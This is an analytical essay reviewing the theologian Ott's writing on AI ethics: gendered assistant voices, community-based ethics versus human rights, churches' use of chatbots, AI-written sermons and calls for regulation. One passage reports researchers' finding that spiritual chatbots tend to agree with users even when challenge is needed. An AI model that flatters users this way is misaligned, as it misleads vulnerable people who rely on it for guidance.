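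Ott is concerned with formation, or how AI shapes its users. Companies gave their assistants polite female voices, which she thinks teach people to associate women with service. People assign a gender even to robot vacuum cleaners that have no voice. Because households use these devices in private, a common response is difficult. Ott reminds her family that Alexa is not female, but admits that this does little about the effect of millions of such devices. In 2021, Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in English and asked users to choose. This supports her point about scale, since Apple's decision reached far more homes than individual parents could. The size of the harm remains uncertain, because calling a vacuum cleaner "she" doesn't show that its owner treats women worse.

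Ott calls the change she wants "transformation". She thinks individual good behaviour cannot remove the ideal, because it works through social systems. She calls for government regulation, corporate accountability and collective action by users.

### Starting from community

Ott recommends "abandoning the project of any normative human construction" rather than making the ideal of the human more inclusive. She asks what would happen if people instead defined rights and regulations by starting from community, which for her includes nature, buildings, animals and machines as well as people. She would then judge any AI system, from a dating app to a drone weapon, by how it affects communities, the planet and individual people, with all their differences.

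If a company wants to build a data centre beside a river, officials who ask only whether the project violates anyone's rights may find that it does not, even if warm waste water kills the fish. Under Ott's approach, the fish and the river count from the start. New Zealand's parliament did something similar in 2017 when it made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two human guardians to speak for it. But New Zealand also kept human rights, so the case supports adding nature to what matters more than it supports replacing the human as the starting point.

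Ott also wants to spread responsibility across everyone involved in a technology. She cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who described the risk of this in 1996: when many people build a computer system, each can blame the others, and the victim has nobody to hold to account. In her article on digital selves, Ott had insisted that a belief in social sin "does not eliminate individual accountability". For AI, that would mean naming, before an accident, who must pay and who has the power to switch the system off.

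Machines are the hardest members to fit into the community Ott describes. No one profits when a guardian represents a river, but a robot's manufacturer would have a financial motive to speak for the robot's interests. Ott does not say whether membership gives a machine any claim on people. Her argument works best if machines belong to the community as buildings do, as things that affect everyone else in it.

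### What the word "human" protects

A more serious objection is that human rights protect people whom communities reject. A refugee or a prisoner may have no neighbours willing to accept him, and a woman with advanced dementia may contribute nothing that her town values, but they still have rights because they are human. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, after a war in which governments killed people who they had decided did not belong to the community.

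Ott's slogans can support this objection too. A woman who says that women's rights are human rights appeals to the category of the human and demands her place in it. Black sanitation workers on strike in Memphis in 1968 carried signs that read "I AM A MAN". The word "man", despite its history, was the best tool they had for protesting the exclusion Ott describes.

Pope Leo XIV also starts from the human. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, a letter about the condition of industrial workers. Ott traces her discipline to a Protestant response to the same industrial upheaval, but she and Leo XIV start from different points. Leo XIII held that people have rights before any state exists, so a government cannot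 take those rights away. By that reasoning, if an algorithm refuses someone a loan or parole, that person is owed a fair hearing whether or not the community would benefit.

Ott could reply that Leo XIII also wrote in *Rerum Novarum* that women are by nature suited to work in the home. In her article on digital selves, Ott criticises this strand of Catholic thought, which defines women by reproduction and ranks them below men. A pope could defend the dignity of every human being and still have a male worker in mind, which is what she means by a normative human.

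Her essay also leaves room for a reply on the main point. An ideal of the human ranks people by how closely they resemble it, whereas human dignity, as its defenders understand it, is a status everyone has in full without having to earn it. Ott's complaints are all about the ranking, and elsewhere she relies on the status, as when she calls each person a "uniquely sacred creation of God" or asks Danielle to see God's image in a stranger on a screen. Even the essay includes particular people among the things an AI system must not harm. On this reading, she can keep human rights as a minimum and use community to judge what lies above it.

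However, Ott could then no longer abandon all normative claims about the human, since "Everyone has this status because they are human" is itself one. She would also need to say which consideration takes priority when they conflict, as her own example of the drone weapon shows. A government might argue that deliberately killing one innocent villager would make a whole region safer, and officials who weigh only the total effect on communities might accept that argument. The villager needs a rule that forbids the killing whatever the benefit. She can claim its protection because she is human, even from people on another continent who have never thought of her as part of their community.

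## AI in churches and the call for regulation, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT's release, Ott published an article in the *Presbyterian Outlook* about what churches should do about AI, titled *Artificial intelligence is here. Now what?* She thought panic over ChatGPT had driven many Christians out of a conversation they ought to be having. She cited a November 2023 survey by Barna, a firm that polls American Christians, in which more than half of respondents thought AI was not good for the church and slightly more said they would be disappointed if their own church used it.

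### The claim that churches already use AI

Ott answers that these churches already use AI. She mentions spam filters, search engines and maps, and says that any church with a website, a Facebook group, online donations, a Bible app or a shared calendar is using AI. This is partly right. Spam filters and the software that orders Facebook posts learn from data, but a calendar or a web page listing service times doesn't need machine learning. Her list also doesn't show that the people surveyed were confused. Someone who said she would be disappointed if her church used AI was probably picturing a chatbot writing the sermon, and she can consistently object to that while keeping her spam filter.

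Ott asks why Christians let Google answer a theological question but recoil from a sermon by ChatGPT, or from Renée, a digital assistant that helps newcomers at the People Church. Part of her answer is that a voice assistant feels more under the user's control. She calls it "artificial narrow intelligence" and contrasts it with the "artificial general intelligence" of ChatGPT, which can pass the bar exam. Her use of the second term is looser than usual. Researchers mostly reserve it for a system that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, which ChatGPT could not do in early 2024.

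The other part of her answer is theological. Christians have long taught that human beings are unique, so a machine that seems to think and converse makes them wonder what is special about people. Ott borrows the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn's reply that worrying about losing ground to machines is itself distinctively human. She then suggests that the capacity for morality might be what sets people apart. This is odd, because only months earlier she had objected to defining the human by an ideal that few people meet, and a newborn baby cannot reason morally. She is more persuasive when she asks readers to notice what they have in common with AI, which has flaws because flawed people build it.

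### Comparing ChatGPT's answers with her own

Ott was the first guest when the *Uncovered Dish*, a church leadership podcast, returned after four years. UM Insight's *Uncovered Dish Christian Leadership Podcast Returns* announced it as an episode on the ethics of generative AI in ministry. Ott typed the hosts' prepared questions into ChatGPT and compared its answers with hers. The two were uncannily similar when the question called for an explanation, such as how AI works or what it might do for education. ChatGPT did worse on ethics, where it often gave a basic answer and added a Bible quotation to make it religious. Its answers also included a warning that it was no substitute for a minister's pastoral care.

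This was an informal test of an early model. Ott judged her own answers against ChatGPT's, knowing which were which. She does not say whether she told it to answer as a Christian ethicist, and without that instruction, a bland answer with a verse attached would be unsurprising.

Later systems did better at some religious writing. In *The priesthood of all chatbots?*, Koons (2025) describes an Episcopal chatbot first called Cathy and then EpiscoBOT. Koons is an Episcopal priest who dislikes the idea, but he found "startling theological nuance" in the prayers it wrote for a baking competition and for a country entering a war. The chatbot also drafted a sermon that compared Jesus's journey to Jerusalem with the way AI systems learn.

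### Why "administrative tasks only" fails

Ott rejects a rule that would let churches use AI only to make everyday administrative tasks easier, because staff cannot always tell which tasks are administrative. A seemingly simple email may express a spiritual need. For example, a man who has not been to church since his wife's funeral might write to ask what time the Sunday service starts. A secretary who recognised his name would telephone him, whereas an automatic reply would only give him the time.

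Ott wants staff to ask what loving one's neighbour requires in each exchange instead of following the rule. Sometimes a quick automatic confirmation is enough. At other times a well-chosen GIF conveys feeling better than words, or the person needs a phone call.

Her example counts against a rule that treats all email as administration, but not against a narrower rule. Koons would gladly hand over the bulletins, the attendance records, the kitchen orders and the 15-page finance report he gets every month, none of which would contain a message from a widower. A church could also require a person to read every incoming message before a machine answers it, and that rule would protect what Ott wants to protect. Under her own approach, someone has to read an email attentively to decide how much attention it deserves, and by then an automatic reply saves very little time.

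Some companies leave that decision to the software. In Christianity Today's *Should We Bring AI into the Church?* (2025), an executive at Gloo, which sells AI to churches, describes chatbots that answer factual questions and pass sensitive conversations to a person. The widower would probably still get an automatic reply, because nothing in the wording of his message is sensitive.

### Seekr and spiritual chatbots

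Ott accepts some use of chatbots for spiritual needs. Her main example is Seekr, a chatbot that Philip Butler, a theologian at Iliff School of Theology, created for Black users. She says many chatbots default to the speech of a stereotypical white woman, whereas Butler designed Seekr's language and images for its users. She quotes his view that such companions lack human nuance but still give people a space to turn inward, and says his research shows they are effective for limited purposes. She thinks they can fill gaps in care, especially for older adults, neurodivergent people and people with social anxiety, as long as they supplement human contact rather than replace it.

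Butler grouped Seekr with Woebot and Wysa, two mental health apps that mostly guided users through set exercises, using replies people wrote in advance. ChatGPT generates each reply and will discuss almost anything, so good results from the older apps are weak evidence about it.

Later reports give some support to Ott's hopes. According to the Gibbons Institute's *AI Companions*, many socially anxious and neurodivergent people say that a chatbot makes them less lonely in the short term. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) describes a family in Chennai, India, who lost a 27-year-old woman in a car crash. A prominent guru told her mother that karma had caused the death. The family turned to ChatGPT, which did not judge them and was available at any hour. They have since found a kinder guru, but his time is limited, so the chatbot fills the sort of gap Ott had in mind.

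The same reports also give reasons for caution. The Gibbons Institute points out that most people use these companions without professional guidance, and often without the knowledge of friends and relatives who would have helped. Researchers told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC, that chatbots tend to agree with users even when spiritual growth may require challenging them. Barone's *As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance* (September 2026) reported that experts were warning of emotional dependency. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) cites research in which 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion, though teenagers are not among the groups Ott names.

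Ott's defence depends on these apps being a "supplement" to human relationships. She writes that neither developers nor users propose them as wholesale replacements for people, but not every developer is so modest. The founder of GitaGPT, whose avatars of the Hindu god Krishna give advice, asked the Associated Press how Krishna could steer anyone wrong. Users can also become dependent on an app even if nobody intends it. Ott holds that people and their tools shape each other, so she has more reason than most to expect that someone who confides in a chatbot every night will come to find friends slow and demanding.

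It is hard to say how common this is among Christians. In Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), 48 percent of practising Christians said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth, compared with 12 percent of pastors. About a third thought its spiritual advice was as trustworthy as a pastor's. But Barna also found that questions about faith are among the least common things practising Christians use AI for.

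### The dispute over sermons

By 2025, when Ott gave her talk to pastors, her list of uses covered most of a church's work, including evangelism, livestreamed worship, accessibility, written and visual material for services, and research for sermons. Her slides describe a trade-off between less human connection in some activities and more time for other responsibilities. She tells pastors to begin by identifying the values that guide their ministry. She also recommends another piece of hers, "Is It Ethical for a Pastor to Use ChatGPT?", though the slides do not give a yes or no answer to that question.

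Barna's *New Research* reports a December 2025 survey of 442 American Protestant pastors, in which only 13 percent said they did not use AI in ministry. Half used it for brainstorming, and 24 percent used it to write or edit sermons. Barna produced the series with Gloo, which has an interest in showing that AI is normal in churches, though 71 percent of the pastors also described themselves as cautious.

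Opponents of AI in the pulpit worry about its effect on preachers. Leo XIV (2026), in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, urged priests to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI because a mind, like a muscle, weakens without use. The theologian Brad East objects to AI precisely because it makes sermon-writing easier. "To me, the drudgery is part of the point," he says in Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025), since he wants preachers to study Scripture themselves. Other clergy in the article reply that AI frees them to sit with the sick, though that benefit depends on whether they spend the saved time that way.

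A writer in The Living Church objects even to a pastor who uses AI only to gather a few details. The writer argues that a pastor's sermons mean something to the congregation because they grow out of hospital visits and conversations with its members.

Koons gives the fullest theological argument. He holds that the Holy Spirit lives in the human heart and co-authors every prayer. Someone who reads a prayer by Thomas Cranmer, the archbishop behind the first Book of Common Prayer, also joins in prayer with Cranmer, but no particular person wrote the chatbot's prayer. Preaching also raises a question of authority, because in his church a preacher needs a calling that the community has recognised, and the local bishop has the first right to the pulpit. Koons grants that the software may one day write better than Cranmer, but says this would change nothing. His objection therefore differs somewhat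 from the fear Ott describes, that a capable machine threatens human uniqueness.

In *Is Using AI in Ministry Morally Defensible At All?*, the parish priest Levenstrong (2026) defends limited use of AI in ministry. His opponents say that no minister may use these tools, so he needs to show only that some uses are faithful under some conditions. He asks colleagues to tolerate these uses, not to adopt them. He also asks for consistency, because the same colleagues drive cars, fly and buy plastic. He responds to the complaint that companies trained their models on books without permission by calling for payment rather than prohibition, though he admits that licensing deals pay large publishers but not a blogger, or a preacher who posted twenty years of sermons. He would accept minimum training for ministers who want to use AI.

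Levenstrong's case is effective against a total ban, but it doesn't answer Koons, who accepts AI for tasks such as mail merges. The comparison with cars doesn't answer Koons either, because people don't use cars as a substitute for prayer.

### Whether values can produce a firm no

Ott presents her values-based approach as flexible and adaptive, and all her examples in the article end in "sometimes". A critic might suspect that someone following it could never refuse anything outright.

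Koons's argument suggests that Ott's method can lead to a firm no. He does roughly what she recommends. He asks what his community believes prayer and preaching are for, looks at how the chatbot works, and then judges each use separately. He accepts using it for attendance records but firmly rejects using it for prayers. On his account, the value of a prayer lies partly in a person's having prayed it, so a better machine cannot supply what is missing. He says sermons should be like love letters, which matter more for being the sender's own than for being good. Someone who thinks a sermon is mainly a way to teach people accurately could use the same method and allow a carefully checked AI draft. Koons's firmness comes from his belief about preaching, and Ott does not say in her article which belief is right.

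A firm prohibition also helps people who are tired or tempted. In the webinar Koons attended, the presenter recommended the sermon feature to preachers after a very busy week, and a pastor working late on Saturday night might be grateful for a decision made earlier, under less pressure. Somebody also has to decide for the whole church when its pastors disagree. Koons asks the bishops for guidance, while Ott relies on "collective discernment" and does not say what happens when it fails to produce agreement.

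Talk of values can also make it harder for a church to refuse a chatbot. Gloo calls its products "values-aligned", and its software reads the statement of faith on a church's website so that the chatbot's answers follow it. In Christianity Today, a Gloo executive calls the technology neutral, though he says that general products like ChatGPT are not. With this approach, the church's values determine what the chatbot says, but whether the church should have one hardly comes up. A church using Ott's method would ask that question, because she denies that technology is neutral.

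### What Ott wants regulated

Ott calls for "regulation of design and production of certain forms of AI", without naming the forms. She wants a discussion of what ethical decision-making designers should build into AI, and she repeats her call for more diverse designers. She also wants congregations to work through her method, perhaps with help from a local computer scientist, and then change their own habits and press for regulation.

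Ott draws on a statement of shared values from AI and Faith, a group of technologists, theologians and scholars from several religions. The values are human life and dignity, spiritual values that transcend materialism, human well-being, human liberty, societal justice and meaningful community. The group uses them to argue for safe and transparent AI, fair algorithms, equal access, stewardship of work, data ownership and civil liberties. It also wants limits on autonomous weapons and on the technological enhancement of human beings.

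All of this may be too general to guide a legislator's vote. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is more specific. It requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise think it was a person, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A congregation could hold the chatbot on its own website to the same standard without waiting for a law.

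Ott approves of the AI and Faith values because they "center humans, rather than technological advancement or profit". This is in tension with her 2023 essay, where she wanted to start from community rather than the human. The two are compatible if she means only that people matter more than profit. But in the article she mentions the environment afterwards, as a concern that "we might add", whereas in the essay she put it at the start. She may have accepted the list as common ground among religions without thinking it complete.

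Neither the article nor the slides for her 2025 talk discuss whether people could lose control of advanced AI or whether it could cause a catastrophe. One slide lists ascribing "infinite power" to digital technologies among the typical responses to them, but this describes an attitude and doesn't indicate her own view of these risks. Levenstrong, by contrast, would restrict superintelligent AI, as he would guns, and sees good reasoning in the argument for stopping the AI race.
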